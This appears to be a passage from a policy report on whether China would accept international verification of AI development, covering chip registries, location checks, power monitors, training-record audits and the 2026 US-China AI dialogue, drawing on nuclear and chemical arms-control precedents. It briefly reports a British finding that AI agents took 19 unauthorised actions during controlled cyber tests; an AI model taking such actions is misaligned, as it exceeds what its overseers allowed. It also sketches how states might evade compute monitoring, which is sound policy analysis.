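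Both sides accepted the sampling results, but the trade ban still depended on relations between them. The release also contains much less tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, than ordinary reactors in China discharge. Japan's limit is 22 trillion becquerels a year, and by the Japanese government's count, China's Qinshan plant released about ten times that in 2021. Beijing replies that water from normal reactors has not touched melted fuel. That difference justifies extra tests for other substances, but it doesn't make Fukushima's tritium more dangerous than Qinshan's. China has not offered Japan the same right to take samples at Qinshan.

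### Is it a double standard?

China supports checks on Iran and North Korea that it doesn't accept itself. Beijing defends this on the grounds that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives nuclear and non-nuclear states different duties. China did not write this rule, and the United States, Russia, Britain and France benefit from it too.

The reply is sound for ordinary safeguards, but the treaty doesn't require any state to adopt the Additional Protocol. In 2006 China voted to call on Iran to ratify the protocol promptly, including its provisions for inspectors' visits, although China's own version, in force since 2002, has no such provisions. The best defence of this difference is that Iran had hidden nuclear work for many years and had to rebuild confidence, whereas the IAEA has never found China in breach. That is a reasonable ground for inspecting Iran more closely.

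The treaty also commits its five nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. China's refusal to negotiate over its growing arsenal is hard to reconcile with that commitment, because states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for progress by all five.

China also treats countries with the same duties differently, which is a more damaging inconsistency. The treaty's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states can't justify pressing Australia harder than Iran, because both are non-nuclear states. Since 2021 China has pressed the IAEA for a special committee to examine safeguards on the nuclear-powered submarines that Australia plans to acquire with American and British help. The concern is legitimate because submarine fuel can be weapons-grade and inspectors can't easily check it at sea. But Australia's submarines are years away, while Iran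 already has uranium enriched to 60 per cent and inspectors can't locate all of it.

Iran may yet provide a clearer test of China's motives. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2026, and Li urged them to build on it, according to Global Times' *China opposes US-pushed IAEA resolution on Iran, calls for return to dialogue* (2026). If a lasting peace followed and Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, China could no longer cite the threat of attack, and its next vote on the board would show how much the treaty duty matters to it.

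## How has Beijing responded to proposals to monitor AI chips, data centers and training?

No government is publicly known to have asked China to let foreigners check its AI chips or data centers, so the best evidence of Beijing's attitude comes from a dispute with the American chipmaker Nvidia, its own proposals for governing AI, and its talks with Washington in 2026.

Most of the monitoring proposals come from researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

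### What the monitors would watch

Most proposals focus on *compute*, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few companies can make these chips, and a building full of them uses as much electricity as a town. Compute is therefore AI's closest equivalent to plutonium, but every large economy also wants AI chips for ordinary business.

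Finding large data centers needs the least cooperation. Satellites can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power supply. Nvidia's H100, a chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, draws about 700 watts, or about 1,400 with its share of servers, networking and cooling, so a cluster of 10,000 would need roughly 14 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of enforcement methods, treats a facility of that size as detectable, but warns that the figure rests on a single analysis and that there is little research on deliberate concealment. A government could hide such a cluster in a factory that already uses a lot of power, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity.

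A *chip registry* would record each chip's serial number, owner and site. *Chip location verification* would then check whether a chip is where its owner says it is.

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which the chip can use to sign messages but its owner cannot read.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number and returns it.
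4. The server checks the signature and the time taken. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip puts the chip at most 100 kilometres away.

If a server in Singapore receives the reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply from a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply proves little, because ordinary network delays could cause it. The owner could also cheat by extracting the key and using it elsewhere.

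The test doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, but the chip has to answer an outside server, using software that its manufacturer usually controls. To confirm that a chip was at a particular Chinese site, someone would need to run trusted servers in or near China, and an offline military cluster would have to connect to the internet.

Inspectors could also visit and check a random sample of chips. If 1 per cent of a declared 100,000 were missing, checking 300 would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the gaps (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). These checks would not detect chips at a site China had not declared.

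The hardest task is to establish what the chips did. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 35 per cent of that speed would take 33 days to reach 10²⁵ operations. An agreement that capped training runs at that level could therefore limit how long a cluster works on one model. Amodo, which builds power monitors and network taps for this kind of work, discusses them in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Power use shows when the chips are busy. Network traffic helps distinguish training, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results, from answering users' questions, which needs far fewer chips to work together.

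A developer could also prove its records are accurate by saving copies of the model during training and handing over a digital fingerprint of each. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but it would no longer match if the developer altered the copy. Inspectors would later pick a stretch of the training at random and rerun it on a computer that both sides trust. If the result matched within small rounding differences, the record would probably be genuine. The computer would need access to the model and its data but must release only a yes or no, like the information barriers that engineers have designed for warheads.

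| Method | What China would have to allow | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Location and rough size of data centers |
| Electricity records | Release of data from its state-owned grid companies | Power use of sensitive sites |
| Chip registry | A declaration of who owns each chip and where it is | How much compute the army and each company have |
| Location checks | Chips that answer an outside server | Locations, and possibly a route for remote interference |
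| On-site inspection | Foreigners inside server halls | Layout, network design and weak points |
| Power monitors and network taps | Equipment that stays inside the data center | When models train and hints of how |
| Training records | A shared computer that reruns part of the work | The model, its data and its training methods, if the computer leaks |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who may speak to foreigners | Anything the staff know |

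The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the last of these, legal protection for employees who vouch for or contradict their employer's claims. China's secrecy laws would make this hard, because Chinese staff would take a grave risk by discussing a military project with a foreign body, and an inspector could not assume they had spoken freely.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, describes essentially the same trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control. Scher and colleagues would allow less invasive checks at sensitive clusters. That would make an agreement easier for both armies to accept, but would also give a cheating government a reason to call a cluster sensitive.

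### Nvidia and the H20

Beijing's clearest reaction to chip tracking came in the summer of 2025. In May, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to have location verification before American companies could export them. The White House's AI plan that July also recommended exploring location verification, which was meant to stop smugglers from getting chips into China.

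Washington had just agreed to let Nvidia resume selling China the H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with American export rules. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of alleged "back doors" in the H20. The regulator cited the American lawmakers' demand for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The regulator published no evidence of back doors, but over the following weeks Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20.

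The regulator's worry had some basis. American politicians were openly proposing that chips report their location, and some researchers had proposed chips that stop working unless their licence is renewed. But no law then required either function, so the regulator was treating proposed features as though they might already be in the chips. China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare helped with that. Either reason could have led the government to make the same accusation.

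The dispute concerned a function that a rival might install and control for its own purposes, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a reciprocal system that its own engineers had examined. It does suggest that starting with American chips and software would be a mistake. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the US Commerce Department, exporters or accredited auditors check where chips are, who uses them and what they do. They add that these checks could help monitor future international agreements. That may be technically true, but China would first encounter the checks as a way to keep it from getting chips.

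Beijing has accepted a related kind of inspection. Under a 2004 understanding, American export officials may visit Chinese buyers to see how they use controlled goods, and China's commerce ministry arranges the visits. After the ministry had long delayed visits, Washington announced in October 2022 that it would penalise companies whose checks could not take place within 60 days. Visits resumed, and that December the US Commerce Department removed about two dozen Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers. As with the audit papers that year, China became more cooperative when its companies were about to lose business. Each visit covers a single buyer of particular goods, which is much narrower than a census of the country's AI chips.

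The same pressure may be weaker with AI chips now. The H200, which is more powerful than the H20, is the best chip Chinese customers can buy with a licence, but US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" as China builds up its own industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping the licensed products to China, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. The less China depends on American chips, the less an American location check can show about its compute. A full count would need Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei to build in similar checks, which only Beijing could order.

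Washington can watch some Chinese AI work without Beijing's permission, because Chinese companies rent computing power abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to data centers anywhere that may serve Chinese companies. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, policy specialist Ryan Fedasiuk recalled a White House statement that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had been trained on servers in Thailand. The rule lets American officials ask who is using such servers, but it may also give Chinese companies another reason to move that work to China, where the officials can't ask.

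The day after the rule appeared, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". He objected to the controls as a whole and did not single out location checks in the remarks that Global Times quoted.

### What China proposes instead

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control and for people to be able to review, monitor and trace it. It also opposes exclusive groups and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, adds risk testing, exchanges of information on threats and systems for tracing AI services. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

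Both documents include oversight of AI, but neither creates a way for one state to check another. Each government would supervise its own companies, as China already does. The United Nations brief lists China, the European Union and the United States as having domestic audits or similar oversight, but adds that developers' own reports do not replace external checks. The same objection would apply if governments promised each other to police their own companies.

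Foreign Minister Wang Yi came somewhat closer to supporting international rules on 23 October 2026. He told two American visitors that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In Xinhua's report, he paired guarding against risks with cooperation and did not mention verification or slower development.

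Beijing prefers the United Nations as the main forum for setting the rules and was cool toward the American-led alternative. In November the United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, promising to work together against theft and smuggling. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) paraphrased foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning as responding that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings". China has long made the same complaint about the Australia Group, and it would probably object in the same way to any chip registry run by Washington and its allies.

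### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Chinese and American officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) describes discussions of AI risks and global governance. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the official dialogue then lapsed.

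Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. The Chinese government announced it as a formal outcome of the summit, while Washington issued no parallel statement for some time, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On this occasion, China was readier than the United States to commit publicly to talks.

On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks and proposed a system for warning each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls stayed off the agenda and that Beijing did not say at once whether it accepted. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments had agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for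 incidents. The White House did not define an incident in its announcement, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and his officials use the term for AI in general.)

Guo welcomed the dialogue on 28 September as an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and said China still wanted the UN at the centre of global governance. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), Bessent said later talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

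The channel would resemble China's missile launch notices, since it needs no inspectors and the sender decides what to disclose. Satellites can detect an unannounced launch, but an accident inside a laboratory may leave no trace outside it. If an AI agent broke into a foreign network, the victim might notice the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was. China could therefore join the channel without revealing much more about its laboratories.

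Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that even this would first require each government to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and that both would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Asia Society reports that Beijing has no evaluator of advanced AI risks with real authority, so China may lack an office that could judge an incident, let alone certify a model to foreigners.

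Bessent said in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share good practice for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is the closest to verification of the subjects the governments have announced. Agreeing how to test a model would help if they later wanted to inspect each other's models, but each would still test only its own. The incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, and the two sides communicated mostly through direct contact between senior officials, VOA reported, citing Reuters.

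Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the three-way meeting that produced the declaration on nuclear risks. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

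This is a declaratory pledge. An officer who approves every target the software suggests still counts as "involved", and outsiders could not see whether anyone had approved a target at all. The pledge suits both sides because neither has to open a command centre to inspectors.

Back in Washington, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reported that he had already told NBC the two had not gone into definitions.

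It is unclear which meeting was the dialogue's first. The White House had promised the "next" exchange by November, implying that the New York talks were the first, but the Anadolu news agency described the November talks as the first. Neither government appears to have published an agenda or joint text from a November session, and the public announcements about the dialogue do not mention verification.

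### What Chinese experts say

Some Chinese scholars have gone further than their government. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on 24 November 2026, examines how the two countries might check each other's commitments. Its twelve writers include Western researchers and two Chinese specialists in international relations, Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. They write that verification "can help countries pursue shared AI safety commitments with greater confidence". They discuss methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and call for research that both sides can trust. They caution that the methods are at different stages of development and need more testing before governments could agree on practical arrangements.

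In August 2026, Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published an essay titled *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. It opens with a British finding that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests. Calling for proof that AI systems are safe is compatible with supporting foreign inspections but doesn't imply it, because a national regulator could demand the same proof.

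Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the same centre, was more cautious in an article for *Foreign Policy*. She argued that the dialogue could manage shared risks, build technical confidence and keep competition from causing a crisis, but would not end the rivalry. Her centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, according to the Chinese edition of CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Specialists from the two countries have had years to discuss these problems, as their weapons scientists did in the 1990s.

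Chinese computer scientists have backed verifiable limits more directly. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, joined Western scientists in Venice in 2024 to call for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, he and others asked governments to agree on internationally verifiable *red lines*, or things no AI system may do.

Such scientists have influenced policy before. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a small group raised the issue of AI safety in China in the late 2010s, and the presence of senior Chinese figures at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain helped make it a possible government priority, though one behind economic growth. China now has an AI safety association that grew out of those efforts. But Beijing can tolerate discussion of verification, which requires no concessions and makes China look responsible,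 without planning to accept it. These statements would be stronger evidence of Beijing's intentions if an official repeated them in the dialogue.

### Washington's own reluctance

The United States has not offered inspections either. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected a "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", though he also said the technology needed watching. A reciprocal agreement would let Chinese inspectors or jointly built monitors into American data centers, including some used for defence work. Bessent says American companies lead, which would give them more to lose if their models leaked.

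Some American arguments for dialogue with China would also confirm Chinese fears. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an Asia Society event in July that dialogue gives Washington a view of China's progress in AI. She asked whether Americans wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese negotiators expressed the same suspicion in the test ban talks.

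IFP wants Washington to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the limit of what the relationship can produce, because China is near enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. While both sides think they can win the race, neither has much reason to suggest inspections first.

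## Which parts of the record carry over to AI, and what do they predict?

Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed inspecting the other's AI industry, so a forecast of China's response has to rely on how it responded to past proposals for other kinds of inspection. That forecast could be wrong if AI monitoring is less like those inspections than it seems, or if China has changed since it accepted or refused them.

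### Do arms control precedents apply to AI?

Most researchers who design AI verification borrow from arms control, and Baker makes the fullest case for this approach. In both fields, monitors have to watch companies as well as governments, protect secrets, expect well-funded cheating and account for a country's whole stock of something with civilian uses. Baker argues that the main obstacles to checking large training runs could become no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. This would require engineers to develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments to set up a limited system that they could strengthen later.

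Nuclear inspections expanded in stages. The IAEA at first covered only research reactors, expanded during the 1960s to all of a country's declared facilities, and began looking for undeclared ones after Iraq's secret programme came to light. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest of these systems, while weaker ones missed secret programmes in several countries. He acknowledges that few states are known to have attempted serious cheating under the strongest systems, so those systems have had few hard tests.

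China's record only partly supports the idea that verification grows gradually. On its northern border, China went from agreeing on principles to accepting binding inspections in seven years. But its 1988 nuclear safeguards agreement had led to inspections at only three facilities by 2020, and when the IAEA strengthened its inspections elsewhere, China accepted the new reports but not the visits. A weak first agreement on AI might also stay weak.

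Other researchers look beyond nuclear weapons. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, also studied chemical and biological agreements and export controls, including cases of non-compliance. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance. China joined the task force in 2007 and hosted a team of foreign assessors in 2018. The reviews have some force because banks are wary of countries the task force lists as having weak controls.

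*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements arms inspectors rely on. Trained experts can check those measurements against objective standards, as with the neutron readings that distinguished one Soviet missile type from another, but no comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. This is a serious objection to a treaty on what models may do, but a weaker one to a treaty on how much compute goes into training them, because chips and electricity are physical too. Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, however. Daley notes that developers can now give a model new abilities by letting it reason for longer, without another training run.

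Daley accepts the analogy between arms control and AI but calls it "methodological, not strategic". Arms control scholarship helps with questions such as what inspectors must see and what else they would learn. But some nuclear treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it. If one country might win a lasting lead in AI, an AI agreement may have no similar balance to build on.

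### Five methods and their precedents

The predictions below run to 2030 and assume that the United States would open its own sites on the same terms. High confidence means a probability of about 80% or more, medium about 67%, and low only slightly above 50%. These probabilities are judgements, because there are too few cases to calculate them from.

| AI monitoring method | Closest precedent, and what China did | What differs for AI | Prediction | Confidence |
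|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centers | Missile counting: built silo fields that satellites could see, and accepted no limit on them | A silo has one use; a satellite can't see which chips a building holds or what they compute | China tolerates it and doesn't interfere | High |
| Visits to data centers | Chemical plant inspections: admitted 508 at civilian plants by the end of 2024 | The secrets are worth more; military and commercial work can share machines | China accepts scheduled visits to commercial sites if many countries join and staying out is costly | Medium |
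| Chip registry and location checks | Nuclear material accounting: opened three civilian sites from its own list; stopped reporting civilian plutonium | Chips are far more numerous and leave no radioactive trace; many are American | China reports commercial chips from a registry it runs itself, and refuses location checks that Americans control | Medium for the registry, high for the refusal |
| Checks on training runs | Warhead inspection: joined UN studies of the methods but has allowed no inspection | A thief could copy a model; rerunning its training needs the data and code | China helps to research the methods but allows no check of a real run | Medium |
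| Visits prompted by suspicion | Test ban inspections: agreed once the treaty required 30 votes of 51, but has not ratified | A training run lasts weeks, and operators can erase its records | China insists on a vote and on evidence from shared monitors; if outvoted, it admits the inspectors | High for the demands, low for admission |

Satellites pose the least difficulty because China can't stop them. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, searched a database of 33 treaties and found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, all in bilateral treaties. China has also signed the test ban treaty, which forbids such interference but is not in force. China's weaker chips may make its data centers easier to find. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, and the resulting systems use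 more electricity than Nvidia's, according to Trivium's *Doing Their Own Work Well* (2025). A Chinese cluster would therefore draw more power than an American one doing the same work.

Visits to data centers would resemble chemical inspections in useful ways. Both industries consist mostly of companies doing legitimate business, and China has officials who know how to receive foreign inspectors. According to China's Foreign Ministry, the country's chemical treaty office is in the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which also regulates telecoms and electronics. The analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can already examine the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, though the rules give no independent outside evaluator continuing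 access. Beijing could therefore compel its companies to cooperate with inspectors if it wanted to.

But AI secrets are worth more than chemical ones. A chemical inspector who memorised a recipe would still need a factory to use it. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte at one byte each and would fit on a pocket-sized drive. The risk of theft worries American companies most, since several leading Chinese developers publish their finished models. Those developers would still want to protect their training data, their methods and anything unreleased.

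They would also have reason to worry about where inspectors work next. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. A hundred inspectors, about as many as the OPCW has, would cost at most $13 million a year at inspectors' pay and at least $50 million at engineers' pay. If an AI inspectorate limited its staff to seven years, as the OPCW does, some inspectors would probably go on to work for competitors of the companies they had visited.

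Military use is a harder problem because the same AI chips can train a medical model one month and a cyberweapon the next. A chemical inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, since sarin has no civilian use. In all four cases where China admitted inspectors, nuclear forces stayed outside the agreement. Negotiators would find it harder to exclude military AI if the Chinese army rents commercial computing power. China could move military work to separate buildings, and *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. But those buildings would then be the obvious place to hide a banned training run, as they would be in the United States.

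Counting chips resembles counting plutonium, and Baker thinks inspectors could adapt the IAEA's methods with at least three layers of defence against cheating. If 10,000 chips were missing from a declared stock of one million, about 300 random checks would probably reveal it. If the same number were missing from ten million, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks, which is still manageable. Knowing whether the declaration was complete would be much harder. Samples cast doubt on North Korea's plutonium declaration in 1992, but a chip doesn't show how many others a factory made, so inspectors would have to examine the production records of Chinese chipmakers.

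Russia supplied the centrifuges for the Chinese enrichment plant under safeguards, but the IAEA inspects it. If American-made chips sent reports to American officials, the United States would be both supplier and inspector, and Beijing's reaction to the Nvidia H20 suggests that it wouldn't agree to this. China would be more likely to accept a registry run by an international body, with checks that Chinese engineers had examined.

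For AI inspections prompted by suspicion, timing would matter as much as it did in the test ban talks. If a banned training run lasted 33 days and monitors needed ten days to notice it, inspectors could arrive as late as day 34, after the run had ended, under the timetable China first proposed for the test ban, which allowed up to 24 days. The treaty itself gives inspectors six days from the request, so they would arrive by day 16, while the chips were still running.

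Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual patterns of computing should trigger inspections automatically, because states rarely accuse a country that has a powerful patron. Automatic triggers would give Beijing something it wanted in the 1990s, when it asked for inspection requests to rest only on the treaty's own sensors, but they would also take away the vote it fought for. Beijing would also want a say in how the triggers worked. Dong writes that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests.

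### What would a trailing power want?

Writers draw opposite conclusions from China's lag behind the United States in AI chips. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing favours international controls because it intends to cheat while Americans obey the law, and because slowing its rivals would help China catch up. They want Washington to deny China the technology instead.

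Daley starts from the same gap but reaches a less hostile conclusion. He considers an agreement requiring both countries to declare large training runs in advance. A country that expected to stay behind might sincerely welcome the warning, while the leader would have less reason to join. Events in Shenzhen fit both his account and Dodge and Hochberg's, since both expect the trailing country to call for controls. Xi urged coordination on AI safety while Trump rejected global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two accounts differ over what China would do once it had signed.

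Dodge and Hochberg offer thin evidence on that point. They cite China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of arms treaties, but not China's conduct under its own arms treaties. That record is mixed. The IAEA has never found China in breach, and China has hosted hundreds of chemical inspections, but the US government doubts that China declared all its past chemical and biological work, and nobody has explained the 2020 signal at Lop Nur. Their point about the law is stronger. An American company that broke the rules would risk lawsuits and leaks to the press, while a Chinese company that did so with official approval would risk much less. Inspections are the usual remedy for such an imbalance, but Dodge and Hochberg think proprietary models make effective verification impossible.

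*AI Dialogue with China*, by the Washington think tank R Street Institute, draws a similar warning from the Soviet Union, which began a huge secret biological weapons programme immediately after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The institute advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing. The convention had no inspections, though, so its failure is mainly an argument against signing a treaty without them.

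China's nuclear record suggests that a country trailing in AI might also hide its position. But the best military reason for hiding warheads, which is to leave an attacker unsure of destroying them all, doesn't apply as well to data centers. A country can deter its enemies even if most of its data centers wouldn't survive a surprise attack, and satellites can already find the large ones. Beijing would have more reason to hide its weaknesses. A full inventory would show Washington how many usable chips Chinese factories make, and American officials could aim export controls at whatever was limiting production.

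The unit used to set a limit would matter too. If a Chinese chip did half the work of an American one, a limit of 100,000 chips for each country would leave China with half the computing power. A limit measured in operations would treat both countries equally, but inspectors would have to learn how fast Chinese chips really are. Either limit could also preserve the American lead. Chinese weapons experts made the same complaint about the test ban in 1993. Advance notice of training runs would not preserve that lead, so China is more likely to accept a duty to declare large runs than a cap on them (medium confidence).

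The optimists rely on what China has already allowed. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside Chinese regulators, a useful precedent for AI. It is a weaker precedent than the chemical plants because the IAEA has selected only three facilities for inspection. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, from MIRI, where Scher works, collects statements by Chinese experts, including Yi Zeng, who signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. He and others quoted there have advised the government but can't make commitments on its behalf.

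The best optimistic argument seems to be that China has opened its industry when the terms were reciprocal and exclusion was expensive, though neither publication makes it. How well this applies to AI depends on what other countries could still withhold. Trivium, citing Reuters, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese chips. Most data centers receive some state money. A threat to cut off American chips is therefore much weaker than it was, though foreign governments could still shut Chinese companies out of their markets and data centers.

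It is uncertain whether Washington would use those threats in talks. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the AI dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices that excludes export controls and access to American models. This would make the talks easier to sustain, but it would also remove the kind of pressure that preceded the audit agreement.

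The forum essay raises a further risk, that Chinese regulators may be too weak or too dependent to enforce a treaty even when Beijing means to comply. Local governments may also be reluctant to report what happens in data centers they have paid to attract. Some of China's largest data centers get subsidies that cut their energy bills by up to half.

### Could better instruments change Beijing's answer?

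*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing: power sensors, network taps, security features built into chips, interviews with staff, whistleblowers and national intelligence.

Power sensors would let inspectors estimate how much computation a data center had done without seeing the model. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at 35 per cent of full speed would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in 30 days. If the sensors showed that the chips had been busy all month, but the operator had declared only 6 × 10²⁴ operations, it would have to explain the missing third.

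Sensors and taps would suit China better than features built into chips, because nobody would have to trust an American chipmaker. Engineers from both countries could examine the devices and attach them to existing chips, including Huawei's, though the most reliable taps would need redesigned hardware. Most of this equipment does not exist yet, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical methods until much more research is done. Methods that rely on people need less preparation, but China's secrecy laws would make them least reliable in China.

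*Verification for International AI Governance* describes a system that combines monitoring hardware in each data center with one jointly checked data center that would process the results. It concludes that governments couldn't verify rules on data center computing today but could after about five years of serious work. It expects only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even then. Yet the closest thing to a specific AI commitment between Trump and Xi is a promise, reported by the Singaporean news site AsiaOne, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

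Nuclear inspectors have solved smaller versions of this problem. Under New START, they counted the warheads on an open missile while soft covers hid the design. Daley wants AI monitors to meet a similar standard, which he calls filterability. It extends Vaynman's idea of demonstrable control to a whole monitoring system. He doubts any system can fully meet that standard against a hostile state. Better analysis would also let a rival infer more from the same data, so the host might release less. The rival would then have more doubts and ask for more access.

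Chinese engineers would very probably join research on such devices. Chinese experts have joined research on warhead verification, but that work has not led to inspections of Chinese warheads. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that disputes over law, commerce and sovereignty may block verification before technical limits do, and it does not settle how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

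### How far can the record be trusted?

Five conditions recur across the four main cases in which China admitted inspectors. With more conditions than cases, many explanations fit the record equally well. Some predictions also rest on very few cases. The chemical convention is the only example of China accepting equal, multilateral inspection across a whole industry. Without the audit agreement, the evidence that Beijing responds to deadlines would come mainly from the American export checks of 2022. The prediction about data center visits depends on both the chemical convention and the audit agreement.

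Some of China's statements are also weak evidence of what it would accept, because other countries were blocking agreement when it made them. Since 2001 it has supported a biological weapons protocol that Washington opposes, and it can call for the test ban to take effect without having to admit inspectors. Its behaviour in the last months of the test ban talks is better evidence, because a treaty was close. It bargained hard over the vote needed to approve an inspection, then settled for less than it had asked for. Beijing's calls for AI safety are more like its support for the biological protocol, since the American president says he will not allow global regulation.

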